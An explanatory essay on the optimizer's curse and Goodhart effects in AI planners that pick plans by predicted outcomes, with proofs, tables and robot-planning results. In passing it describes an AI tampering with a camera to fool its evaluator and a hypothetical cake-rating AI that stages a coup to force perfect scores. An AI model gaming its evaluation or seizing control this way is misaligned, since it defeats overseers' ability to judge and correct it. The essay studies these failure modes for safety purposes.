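# The optimizer's curse and extremal Goodhart when plans are chosen by predicted consequences

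## Choosing a plan by what a model predicts it will do

Some AI systems choose what to do by forecasting where each of many possible plans would lead and carrying out the one with the best forecast. Robots that plan with a learned model of their surroundings work this way, and a company that ranks investment projects by estimated return does the same less formally. The chosen plan tends to be one whose forecast was too optimistic, so the result falls short of the forecast. The optimizer's curse and extremal Goodhart are two different reasons why this happens.

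### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that holds a diamond. Its many sensors and actuators can work together in complicated ways to stop a robbery. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the actuators, so an AI operates them.

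The AI chooses actions by first trying them out on a learned model. The model takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next if the vault carries out that sequence. People look at the predicted footage and judge whether they like it. They can't watch footage for every candidate sequence, so engineers train another model to predict their judgments. The AI then searches for the sequence that this second model rates highest, and the vault executes it. The arrangement is appealing because nobody needs to understand the actions, many of which would be far too complicated for a person to follow.

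Nearly every planner of this kind has the same three parts. A plan is a sequence of actions the system could take, and the predictor forecasts what would happen if the system carried out a given plan. The evaluation turns that forecast into a rating. The search determines which plans get a forecast and keeps the one with the best rating.

Working systems also have these parts, such as the planners for simulated robots that Zhang and Li (2026) study in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* The goal is given as a picture. The predictor, which engineers call a world model, forecasts what the camera would see after the plan, in a compressed code for images. The evaluation is the distance between that forecast and the code of the goal picture, with shorter distances rated higher. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) divides the system into only two parts, the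 world model and a planner that generates, evaluates and improves the candidates. Treating the evaluation as a separate part is useful because it can fail even when the other parts work.

Christiano and colleagues make two simplifications. Their vault takes all its actions at once, without observing the results and replanning, and the reader may imagine the search as brute force. Zhang and Li found that a planner on a simulated maze task succeeded in 77.1% of episodes when it planned once and in 91.0% when it replanned along the way. Replanning gives the system a chance to correct a bad choice, but it doesn't help if the first mistake can't be undone.

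### Predicted value, true value and error

A plan's true value, V, is how good its actual consequences would be. Its predicted value, U, is the evaluation's rating of its predicted consequences. The error is X = U − V, which is positive when the predicted value is too high. The search strength, N, is the number of plans the search compares.

Suppose the vault compares five plans on a scale from 0 to 100. The numbers are imaginary.

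| Plan | Predicted value U | True value V | Error X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock the outer door | 49 | 55 | −6 |
| Lock the outer door and sound the alarm | 65 | 62 | +3 |
| Shut the robber between two doors | 71 | 80 | −9 |
| Lower the diamond into the floor | 78 | 64 | +14 |
| Fill the room with fog | 48 | 50 | −2 |

The five errors add up to zero, so the predictor is not optimistic on average. But the vault lowers the diamond into the floor, because that plan has the highest U, 78, and it gets 64. This is 14 points below the forecast and 16 points below the best plan on the list, which was to shut the robber between two doors. It is only slightly better than choosing at random, since the average true value of the five plans is 62.2. The vault could not have made a better choice from the numbers it had, because the V column only becomes visible afterwards.

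One table shows that this can happen. To show that it happens on average takes a proof, with assumptions about X.

Released planners show the same pattern. Zhang and Li ran a small search in each of 144 episodes of the maze task, then executed every candidate from the last round in the simulator. At least one candidate reached the goal in 130 episodes, but the top-rated candidate reached it in only 81. In the other 49, the search had found a working plan but gave a failing one the highest rating. Choosing by rating was still better than choosing at random, which would have succeeded 34% of the time, compared with 56% for the top-rated candidate.

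### Three sources of disappointment

A plan can have a large X because the predictor is wrong about what will happen. For example, the forecast shows the diamond on its pedestal, but after the vault carries out the plan, the camera shows an empty pedestal.

An evaluator can also misread a forecast that comes true. The camera may show a diamond on the pedestal, as predicted, when the diamond is a fake or someone has tampered with the camera. Christiano and colleagues worry about this case. They want to train a reporter, a component that answers questions about what the predictor believes, such as whether the diamond is still in the room. If the predictor gets the footage right because it has taken the tampering into account, information about the tampering must be somewhere in its computation, and an honest reporter could reveal it. But an honest reporter would also repeat the predictor's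 mistaken beliefs, so it wouldn't correct bad forecasts.

A plan can also go wrong when the forecast is accurate and the evaluator understands it perfectly, because the stated goal was never what anyone wanted. Christiano and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of an AI that is trained with rewards for making delicious cakes, scored from 1 to 10. Once it is clever enough, it stages a coup and forces all humans to rate its cakes 10 for the rest of time.

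One extra measurement separates wrong predictions from the rest. Carry out the plan, record what really happens, and let the same evaluator rate the real footage. Call that rating R. Then

X = (U − R) + (R − V).

The term U − R comes from the predictor alone. The term R − V would remain even if the predictor were perfect, and it includes the evaluator's misreadings and any fault in the stated goal.

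Researchers have made this comparison on simulated robots, and the answer depends on the task. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) used Metaworld, a collection of tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door. They measured how well the planner's own ratings separated successful plans from failures, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The ratings scored 0.94 when based on real outcomes but 0.54 when based on predicted ones, so errors in the predictions made a reliable rating method little better than chance.

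Zhang and Li measured how far the top-rated candidate fell short of the best one, as a percentage of how far a random pick fell short. In the maze, rating real outcomes instead of predicted ones cut this figure from 61% to 6%, so there too the predictor caused most of the shortfall. But on Push-T, where the robot must push a T-shaped block into position, the same change cut it only from 58% to 53%. Even a perfect predictor would have left most of the shortfall, because distance between images was a poor guide to success among those candidates.

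Wrong prediction is the main subject from here on. The same mathematics covers a deceived evaluator and a misstated goal, since it starts from U, V and X and does not depend on where X came from. However, its assumptions may not be equally plausible in each case. For example, predictions might well be too high about as often as they are too low, while a fake diamond only makes things look better than they are.

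### Why a good test record may not carry over

A vault's owner would presumably test a predictor before trusting it with the vault, by comparing its forecasts for some plans with the outcomes and averaging the errors. If the average error is small, why should the plan that the search picks differ from the plans in the test?

A low average error can hide rare, large errors. Suppose the predictor overrates one plan in a thousand by 50 points and gets all the others exactly right. The average error is then a twentieth of a point, and a test on 200 plans has about an 82% chance of including no overrated plan. If the search then compares 9,000 plans, about nine of them will be overrated, and the chance that none will be is roughly one in 8,000. Although the test was an accurate guide to 999 plans in every thousand, the search will choose one of the overrated plans unless some correctly rated plan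 is more than 50 points better than all of them.

The plans may also be very different from the behaviour the predictor was trained on. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) points out that engineers typically train these predictors on recordings of expert behaviour, whereas the planner it examines selects actions solely to improve the rating, whether or not any expert would act that way. The forecasts are less accurate in unfamiliar situations, and the errors accumulate because the predictor bases its forecast of each step on the previous one.

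A predictor's region of competence is the set of plans on which its errors are as small and as unbiased as its tests suggest. This region is hard to mark off. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tried the obvious boundary, the range of actions in the training data, on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Only 3% of the actions in the planner's plans lay outside that range, yet the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. When they forced every action back into range, the figure was still 16%, because the predictor was wrong about combinations of actions that were individually ordinary.

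Christiano and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the SmartVault's predictor may need repeated training on increasingly sophisticated plans. They set this aside because it doesn't affect the problem they are studying.

The search maximizes U and has no access to the error X. Since U = V + X, a plan can get a high U from either term. People often describe this as if the search were hunting for mistakes, which fairly describes the result but not the process. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), for instance, says that optimisers "actively seek out inputs" where the model has hallucinated large returns or complete safety.

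### Sampled plans and constructed plans

N is easy to define for sampled plans, which come from a fixed list. If a planner draws 1,000 plans at random, rates them all and takes the best, N is 1,000. The search can only choose among the errors already on the list, not change them.

Most planners used in practice build a plan by repeated improvement instead. One common procedure, the cross-entropy method, draws a few hundred action sequences at random, keeps the handful with the best ratings, draws new sequences near those, and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. The planner that Jia and colleagues used on Push-T draws 300 sequences in each of 30 rounds, which makes 9,000 ratings for a single plan. It then executes the average of the best sequences from the last round. Zhang and Li observe that such planners never rate this average.

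The later rounds can contain plans that random drawing would hardly ever produce. On Push-T, Zhang and Li executed the candidates from the last round of each search and found that a random one succeeded 1.8% of the time after 5 rounds of 64, and 66.7% of the time after 30 rounds of 300. So 9,000 ratings in a search of this kind are equivalent to many more than 9,000 random draws. For a constructed plan, then, N can only be an equivalent number, the number of random draws it would take to find a plan with so high a U.

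Jia and colleagues derive a limit on how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best one, given N and the typical size of the errors. To do this, they have to assume that the list of candidates does not depend on the errors. The cross-entropy method breaks this assumption, because overrating a plan in one round makes similar plans more likely to be sampled in the next. Jia and colleagues therefore treat their results as predictions to test on real planners rather than as guarantees.

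Gradient descent starts from one plan instead of a list. It computes which small change to the actions would most improve the rating, makes that change, and repeats. Agrawal and colleagues compared the distance to the goal that the model predicted for such plans with the actual distance in the simulator. On 50 maze problems, the difference (U − R in the notation above) grew as gradient descent went on, while there was practically no gap with the cross-entropy method. They suggest that sampling is more robust to errors in the model.

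That does not seem to hold in general. Tian and colleagues ran the cross-entropy method on the same maze task and also found nothing wrong, since the final plan solved every problem that any earlier plan had solved. But when they ran it on Wall, a task where the agent has to get through a door between two rooms, the current plan solved 56% of 148 problems after 11 rounds and only 39% after 30, even though its predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking.

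*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the two effects behind such failures after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high predicted value also selects for error that was already present among ordinary plans. The model therefore overestimates the chosen plan's value on average, which Smith and Winkler (2006) called the optimizer's curse in their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*. In extremal Goodhart, selecting for a high predicted value leads to plans where the usual relation between predicted and true value no longer holds.

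## Why the best-looking plan is overestimated

Smith and Winkler show that the optimizer's curse arises even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that the errors for any given option would average to zero over many repetitions of the analysis.

Smith and Winkler cite others who had noticed something similar. K. C. Brown wrote a 1974 note on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for investment projects, and Harrison and March wrote a 1984 article on "postdecision surprises", the differences between an option's actual value and its estimated value.

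### The proof

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives the proof in a few lines. Call the plan with the highest rating k and the plan with the highest true value m. The planner knows which plan is k but not which is m. Since k has the highest rating, U(k) is at least U(m). Since m has the highest true value, V(m) is at least V(k). Therefore

U(k) − V(k) ≥ U(k) − V(m) ≥ U(m) − V(m).

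The left side is the chosen plan's error, and the right side is the best plan's. Among the SmartVault's five plans, k was lowering the diamond into the floor and m was shutting the robber between two doors, so the chain is 14 ≥ −2 ≥ −9.

If the predictions were made many times, with the same true values but new errors each time, the chosen plan could vary, because it depends on the errors. But m would always be the same plan, because it depends only on the true values, so its errors would average zero. The chosen plan's error is never smaller than m's, so the chosen plan's average error can't be below zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog article, adds that this average is exactly zero only if the planner is certain to pick m.

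The proof needs few assumptions. The errors can have any distribution, be larger for some plans than for others, and depend on one another. Only the estimate of the truly best plan has to be unbiased. If the predictor underrates that plan by 5 points on average, the proof shows only that the average error for the chosen plan is at least −5. A sufficiently pessimistic predictor can therefore avoid the curse, but its forecasts for most plans will be too low.

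The proof assumes a search that rates every plan on a fixed list that includes m. A planner that builds its plan by repeated improvement may stop at a plan rated lower than m would have been, and then the proof no longer applies. If the optimizer does reach the highest rating, there can be any number of possible plans, even infinitely many. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, find the same bias in decisions that an optimizer fits to limited data, such as the weights of 40 assets in a portfolio based on only 100 observations. They derive it from Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages.

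### How large the overestimate is

Smith and Winkler start with options that all have the same true value. The errors in the estimates are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Picking the highest estimate then means picking the largest error. According to their figures, which Ben-Haim reproduces, the largest of three such errors averages 0.85σ.

The planner overrates its choice unless all N errors are negative. Each error has an even chance of being negative, so the chance that all of them are is 1 in 2^N. The planner therefore overrates its choice seven times in eight with three plans, and 1,023 times in 1,024 with ten.

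| Number of plans N | Average overestimate, in units of σ | √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

The figures for 2, 3 and 10 plans come from Smith and Winkler, and the rest follow from the same normal distribution. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a LessWrong essay, quotes the figure of about 2 for 30 options from Russell and Norvig's AI textbook. If the SmartVault's errors had a standard deviation of 10 points and it chose among 30 equally good plans, its forecast would be about 20 points too high on average.

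The overestimate keeps growing as the search widens, but slowly. Going from 100 plans to 10,000 adds 1.34σ, and another hundredfold increase adds only 1.01σ. The last column gives the usual approximation, σ√(2 ln N), which is really an upper limit. To derive it, take any positive number t. The exponential of t times the largest error is one of the N terms e^(tX), so it can't exceed their sum. For a normal error, e^(tX) averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the sum averages N times that. And the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials (Jensen's inequality again). Putting these together,

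e^(t·E[max X]) ≤ N·e^(t²σ²/2),

and taking logarithms and dividing by t,

E[max X] ≤ (ln N)/t + tσ²/2.

The right side is smallest when t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). For independent errors, the actual average is 83% of this limit at a hundred plans and about 93% at a million. The derivation assumes that the errors are normally distributed but not that they are independent, so the limit also holds when they are related. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when the error is heavy-tailed, hard optimization of a measure can even work against the goal.

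### Plans of different value

Equal true values are the worst case in one sense, since even perfect estimates couldn't separate the options. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ and errors with a standard deviation of 1. The figures in their 2006 paper were wrong, and *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced them.

| Separation Δ | Overestimate in the 2006 paper | Corrected overestimate | Chance of picking the best option |
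|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

According to the correction, the old figures came from a simulation error that Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants had pointed out. They match the winning estimate minus the true value of the best option, rather than minus the true value of the option that won. That difference is the middle term in the proof's chain. At a separation of 2, for example, the winning estimate averages about 2.05, and subtracting the best option's true value of 2 leaves 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures twelve years after the correction.

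At a separation of 1, the planner picks the best of three options 73% of the time and still overestimates its choice by 0.54 on average. Some of this overestimate comes from correct choices, because the best option is more likely to be chosen when the error in its estimate is positive. In a July 2026 blog post, *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman writes that the problem is an overly optimistic naive estimate of the result, not bad decisions by the optimizer. He and two co-authors had independently found the same bias in a 2007 paper about decision trees with many two-way choices.

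An optimistic forecast can still cause a bad decision if someone compares it with an option that wasn't among the original plans. If a security firm had offered the SmartVault's owner a guaranteed result worth 70, she would have turned it down because the forecast was 78, and she would have got 64.

### Errors that all plans share

Adding the same amount to every plan's rating leaves the order of the plans unchanged. Suppose the SmartVault's predictor models robbers as clumsier than they are, and this adds 10 points to every rating. The vault still chooses the same plan and gets the same result, but the owner's expectations are 10 points too high.

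Smith and Winkler think shared errors are common in practice. For instance, the estimates for several ways of developing an oil field may all rest on one guess about how much oil is there. They illustrate the effect with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the winning estimate is too high on average by half the fixed amount. If the errors always agree, the winning estimate is too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero. If they always disagree, the planner always picks the option whose estimate is too high, so the overestimate is the full amount.

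If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ, and the errors of every pair of plans have the same correlation ρ, the effect of correlation is easy to calculate. Each error is the sum of a part shared by all plans, with variance ρσ², and a part specific to that plan, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². The shared part averages zero and doesn't affect which plan is chosen. The plan-specific parts are independent, with standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ), so the overestimate is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). For 100 equally good plans, the overestimate falls from 2.51σ with independent errors to 1.25σ at a correlation of 0.75.

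A learned predictor probably makes similar mistakes about similar plans, and to that extent the figures for independent errors overstate the problem. A shared error doesn't affect the choice among the plans that share it, but it can still distort the choice between those plans and others. If the predictor overrates fog, and only some plans use it, the SmartVault will choose fog too often.

### The winner's curse in auctions

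The winner's curse follows from the same arithmetic. In *Goodhart's Curse*, AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of an auction for an item worth $10 to every bidder. Each bids an unbiased estimate of its value and is as likely to be $2 over as $2 under, but the winner is probably someone who was $2 over.

In an auction, many people estimate the value of one item, whereas a planner estimates the values of many plans. The item is worth $10 whoever wins it, so the winner's mistake is paying too much. A planner that overestimates a plan may also pass over a better one. A bidder can correct for her error by bidding below her estimate, by an amount that depends on how many others are bidding and what they are likely to do. A planner has no rivals to predict, but if it constructs its plans instead of sampling them, it may not know how many options it has in effect compared.

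### Correcting the ratings

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a plan's rating as evidence about its value instead of as the value itself. This requires knowing how large the rating errors tend to be, as well as the prior distribution, which describes how true values vary across plans before anyone has rated them.

Suppose the true values follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ. The errors are independent of the true values and normal, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true value v, given a rating u, is proportional to the density of v multiplied by the density of the error u − v:

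exp(−(v − μ)²/2τ² − (u − v)²/2σ²).

The exponent is quadratic in v, so this is another normal distribution, and its mean is at its peak. At the peak the derivative of the exponent is zero, which gives (v − μ)/τ² = (u − v)/σ². Solving for v,

E[V | U = u] = μ + (u − μ) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This average, given the evidence, is called the posterior mean. The formula moves every rating the same fraction of the way toward μ, which statisticians call shrinkage. Ratings hardly move when the errors are small compared with the differences between plans, but as the errors grow, even an outstanding rating moves most of the way to μ.

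If μ = 0, τ = 1, σ = 1 and the search covers 100 plans, each rating is the sum of two independent quantities with variance 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest of the 100 ratings averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. According to the formula, half of this is the plan's expected true value, about 1.8, and the other half is error. A plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average, and the best of the 100 would be worth about 2.5. The search is therefore well worth doing, but the chosen plan falls short of its forecast by about 1.8 on average.

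The same calculation for other sizes of error gives these averages.

| Standard deviation of the error σ | Highest of 100 ratings | Expected true value of that plan | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

In each row, the correction fixes the forecast but doesn't change which plan is chosen, because it moves all the ratings toward the same point by the same fraction. If the errors are much larger for some plans than for others, the formula shrinks those plans' ratings more, and the choice can change.

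### Why a correct posterior mean escapes the curse

A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that adjusting the estimates only produces new estimates, which leaves the planner with the same problem. The worry is reasonable, because the planner still picks the plan with the highest estimate, and that estimate could still be too high.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* contains a short proof that it isn't. Let D stand for everything the planner knows when it chooses, including all N ratings, and let M(i) be the posterior mean of plan i, that is, E[V(i) | D]. The planner chooses some plan k by a rule that uses only D. Once D is known, k is settled and M(k) is a definite number. V(k) is still uncertain, but its average given D is M(k), because that is what M(k) means. So

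E[M(k) − V(k)] = E[M(k) − E[V(k) | D]] = E[M(k) − M(k)] = 0.

The proof doesn't depend on which rule the planner uses. The planner could choose the plan with the highest posterior mean, the plan with the second highest, or the plan that comes first alphabetically, and the average error would still be zero.

This is consistent with the earlier proof, because posterior means are not unbiased in the sense the proof requires. In the worked case, a plan with a true value of 2 gets a rating of 2 on average, but its corrected rating averages only 1. The correction underrates good plans and overrates poor ones. But among all plans with a corrected rating of 1, the true values average 1. The planner needs this property because it has the ratings, but not the true values, when it chooses. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of "proper conditioning".

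The same reasoning shows that choosing by posterior mean is at least as good, on average, as choosing by raw rating. If j is the plan with the highest raw rating, its expected true value is M(j), which is at most the highest posterior mean.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof averages over true values as well as errors, and the true values have to come from the same prior distribution that the planner used. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* reaches this condition by considering a very wide prior. Shrinkage then does almost nothing, so it is puzzling that the corrected ratings should be safe from the curse when the nearly identical raw ratings are not. The explanation is that if the true values really were so widely spread, the best plan would usually be far ahead of the others and the planner would seldom pick the wrong one. The curse comes back if the planner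 merely assumes a wide spread.

The overestimate returns if the planner assumes that true values vary more than they do. In the worked case, their standard deviation was 1. A planner that assumed 3 would shrink the top rating by only a tenth, predict 3.2 and get 1.8. If it assumed 0.5, it would predict 0.7 and get 1.8, so the result would be better than predicted but the forecast would still be bad. According to the article, the first mistake is likely to be more common because people express ignorance with a wide prior, so some overestimate generally survives the correction.

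Ben-Haim asks where the distributions should come from. The ratings themselves provide some of the information. Smith and Winkler suggest a hierarchical prior, which treats the centre of the distribution as uncertain too, so that the estimates shrink toward a mixture of the assumed mean and the average of the ratings. But ratings alone can't show how far to shrink. If they have a variance of 2, the true values and the errors might each contribute 1, or the true values might contribute 1.9 and the errors 0.1. The correct fraction of each rating's distance from the mean to keep is 0.5 in the first case and 0.95 in the second, yet the same list of ratings could come from either. Telling the two cases apart requires carrying out some plans or finding another way to measure the errors.

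The rule for choosing a plan also must not use any information that the posterior mean leaves out. If a salesman knows which plans are duds and recommends one of them, his recommendation uses information outside D, so the proof does not apply to a plan chosen on his advice.

### Searching for flaws in the correction

Yudkowsky objects in *Goodhart's Curse* that the Bayesian remedy assumes a perfect prior and perfect variance estimates. He argues that if either has a large flaw somewhere, a search over a very wide space of possibilities will find and magnify it.

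An invented example shows how this can happen. The true values again have a standard deviation of 1, and the planner assumes that every error does too. That is correct for 99% of plans, but the errors for the other 1% have a standard deviation of 5, and the planner can't tell which plans those are. A search over ten plans has a 90% chance of including none of them, in which case the correction works as intended. A search over 10,000 plans includes about a hundred. The highest rating among the ordinary plans is then about 5.4, while the highest among the badly measured ones is about 12.8. The planner halves the 12.8 to 6.4 and carries out that plan, but its expected true value is 0.5, compared with 2.7 for the highest-rated ordinary plan.

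One plan in a hundred is badly measured, but the planner almost always chooses one of these. It would have done better with a much smaller search. Choosing from 100 plans, none of them badly measured, it would have got 1.8.

Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats regressional Goodhart, but he withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019). He says the usual argument assumes that the prior is objectively correct, or at least that it contains a true hypothesis. He finds this unrealistic because the planner is a small part of a world that is more complicated than any distribution the planner could explicitly use. *AISC team report*, from the research programme AI Safety Camp, adds that a planner has to rely heavily on its prior because the designers usually have little data about the best actions.

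Still, the correction doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. Suppose the planner's posterior means are off by at most ε for every plan the search could reach. The correct posterior mean of the chosen plan is then at most ε below the planner's forecast, so the average overestimate is at most ε. The loss from choosing the wrong plan is at most 2ε, because the planner may overrate its choice by ε and underrate the best alternative by ε. Widening the search doesn't raise these bounds unless it reaches plans whose posterior means are off by more than ε.

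Some flaws cause larger mistakes as the planner searches more plans. If the planner keeps 55% of each rating when it should keep 50%, the mistake is 5% of the rating. But when the errors are normal, the highest rating grows slowly with the number of plans. With a million plans and the values of the worked case, the highest rating is about 6.9 and the mistake is about 0.34. Yudkowsky's objection is therefore much stronger against a prior that is badly wrong about a few plans than against one that is slightly wrong about all of them. In the invented case, the forecast for the chosen plan was 5.9 too high, and no bound of this kind would have been reassuring.

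An owner who only wants a reliable forecast can get one from a second estimate, without a prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* considers options that each have two unbiased estimates, A and B, with independent errors. The planner chooses the option with the highest A and forecasts its value from B. Since the errors in B had no influence on the choice, they still average zero for the chosen option. In the invented case, estimate B for the chosen plan would average 0.5, which would reveal that A was too high. This works however many plans are searched, but only if the errors are independent. Two predictors that learned from the same recordings may well overrate the same plans.

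The best general reply to Yudkowsky is probably Demski's calibrated learning. A calibrated system compares its past forecasts with what happened and corrects for any systematic difference. In Demski's example, plans with forecasts above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average. The system learns to mark them down, and the plans it then ranks highest have forecasts of about 0.989. It can make this correction without a correct prior or an explanation of what went wrong.

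Calibration would help a lot in the invented case. With enough records, the planner could learn the average true value of plans at each raw rating. This average rises to about 1.8 at a rating near 4.2, then drops sharply because most plans with much higher ratings are badly measured. The calibrated planner would choose a plan rated about 4.2 over the one rated 12.8, predict a value of 1.8 and get 1.8 on average. That is less than the 2.7 it could get by knowing which plans were badly measured, but far more than the 0.5 it would get without calibration.

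The records are hard to get. In this case only about one plan in 280 has a rating of 4.2 or more, so a test on 200 random plans would include fewer than one such plan on average. The planner could learn from the plans it carries out, as long as it survives its early mistakes. Demski thinks calibration does much to solve regressional Goodhart but not extremal Goodhart, because a system can't have learned much about extreme values it has rarely encountered.

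## When more search still pays despite prediction error

A plan chosen by its rating does worse than its forecast and worse than the truly best plan would have done. The optimizer's curse covers only the first shortfall, while regressional Goodhart, which treats the error X as noise, includes both.

In the earlier case of 100 plans, where true values and errors both had a standard deviation of 1, shrinking the ratings removes the first shortfall. The second, about 0.7, remains because the planner still chooses the same plan.

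Garrabrant devised the four-part classification that he and Manheim use. Besides regressional and extremal Goodhart, it includes causal Goodhart, where someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, and adversarial Goodhart, where someone with different goals games the measure. Garrabrant considers regressional Goodhart by far the most benign type because the option with the highest U, though overrated, is still better in expectation than any option with a lower U. If that is always true, noise in the ratings is never a reason to search less.

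### Normal and heavy-tailed errors

Whether more search still helps despite prediction error depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose true values are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors are independent of them. The errors might follow the same normal distribution, or they might follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is also bell-shaped but produces extreme values much more often. A normal error exceeds 10 about once in 10²³ plans, and a Student-t error does so about once in 940.

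| Rating U | Expected V, normal error | Expected V, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

With normal errors, the expected true value of a plan is half its rating. With Student-t errors, the expected true value peaks at about 1.0, for a rating near 3.3, and then falls, so a plan rated 20 is worth less on average than a plan rated 1. The larger variance of the Student-t errors, 3 instead of 1, doesn't explain the fall, because with normal errors of variance 3 the expected true value would keep rising, from 2.5 at a rating of 10 to 5 at a rating of 20.

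The difference comes from the most likely way to reach a high rating. If both parts are normal, a rating of 10 made up of V = 5 and X = 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as one made up entirely of error. This is because a normal variable's probability falls faster and faster away from its mean, so two moderately unusual values are much more likely than one extreme value. With a Student-t error, V = 0 with X = 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as an even split, so a high rating mostly indicates a large error. A plan with a slightly higher V still needs a slightly smaller error to reach the same rating, but for large U this adds only about 4/U to the expected true value.

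Garrabrant's claim holds for independent errors if the logarithm of the error's probability density is concave, meaning that its graph never bends upward. A higher rating is then always at least as good evidence of a high V as a lower one. The normal and exponential distributions have this property, but the Student-t distribution lacks it in its tails.

A rating of 10 is also much rarer with normal errors (about one plan in 1.3 trillion) than with Student-t errors (about one in 890). It is therefore more useful to compare searches of the same size.

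| Number of plans N | Expected V of the top-rated plan, normal error | Expected V of the top-rated plan, Student-t error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.82 |
| 30 | 1.44 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.44 | 0.03 |

With heavy-tailed errors, a planner does best by comparing about 30 plans. If it compares a million, it does about as well as it would by choosing at random. If it knew the distribution of the errors, it could choose a plan rated about 3.3 and get 1.0 on average, however many plans it had searched. More search would then do no harm, but beyond some point it wouldn't help either.

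### What happens as selection becomes extreme

In the LessWrong post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Kwa and Thomas (2023) state two general results that cover these cases. They model optimization as accepting a random plan from those rated at least t, and ask how the plan's expected true value changes as t increases. Both results assume that the prediction error X and the true value V are independent. The proofs are in a technical appendix, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*.

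In the favourable result, the expected true value grows without limit if V has a finite mean and no upper limit, and if the chance of an error above t + 1, divided by the chance of an error above t, goes to zero as t increases. This condition on the error is stricter than the usual meaning of light-tailed, because the tail must be lighter than that of every exponential distribution. Normal errors and errors with a fixed maximum size both satisfy it.

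The proof compares plans worth less than c with plans worth more than c + 1, for any value c. To reach a rating of t, a plan in the worse group needs an error of at least t − c, while an error of t − c − 1 is enough for a plan in the better group. By assumption, as t grows, that difference of one makes the worse group's chance of reaching t negligible compared with the better group's, however rare the better plans are. Nearly all the accepted plans are then worth at least c. Since this holds for every c, the expected true value of the accepted plans grows without bound as t increases.

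The unfavourable result has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. The chance that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a large x is about twice the chance that one of them does, because such a sum is usually large on account of a single huge error.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a factor of t. Precisely, for some p above 1, t^p times the chance that V exceeds t, divided by the chance that X exceeds t, goes to zero.

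The expected true value of an accepted plan then returns to the average of all plans. Kwa and Thomas call this catastrophic Goodhart.

Their proof divides the accepted plans into four groups. Plans with a very low V need an even larger error to be accepted, and there are too few of them to matter. Plans whose V accounts for nearly the whole rating are also rare, because V has the lighter tail. In the third group, V and X are both fairly large, which is less likely than one enormous error. The remaining plans have an ordinary V and an enormous error. The tail of X is so flat at that distance that a slightly better plan is barely more likely to be accepted than a slightly worse one, so the true values of these plans are distributed almost as they were before selection.

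Exponential errors give a result between these two. If V is standard normal and the error is exponential with mean 1, the expected true value rises and levels off at 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find a similar plateau when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Once the threshold is high enough, further selection does not change the expected value, which is about 0.90 if the errors average 0.1 and about 0.58 if they average 1.

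True values can be heavy-tailed too. If V has a sufficiently heavier tail than X, the second theorem applies with V and X swapped, and very high predicted values come almost entirely from true value. The size of the largest errors therefore matters only relative to how exceptional the best plans are.

| True value | Error | Expected true value under extreme selection |
|---|---|---|
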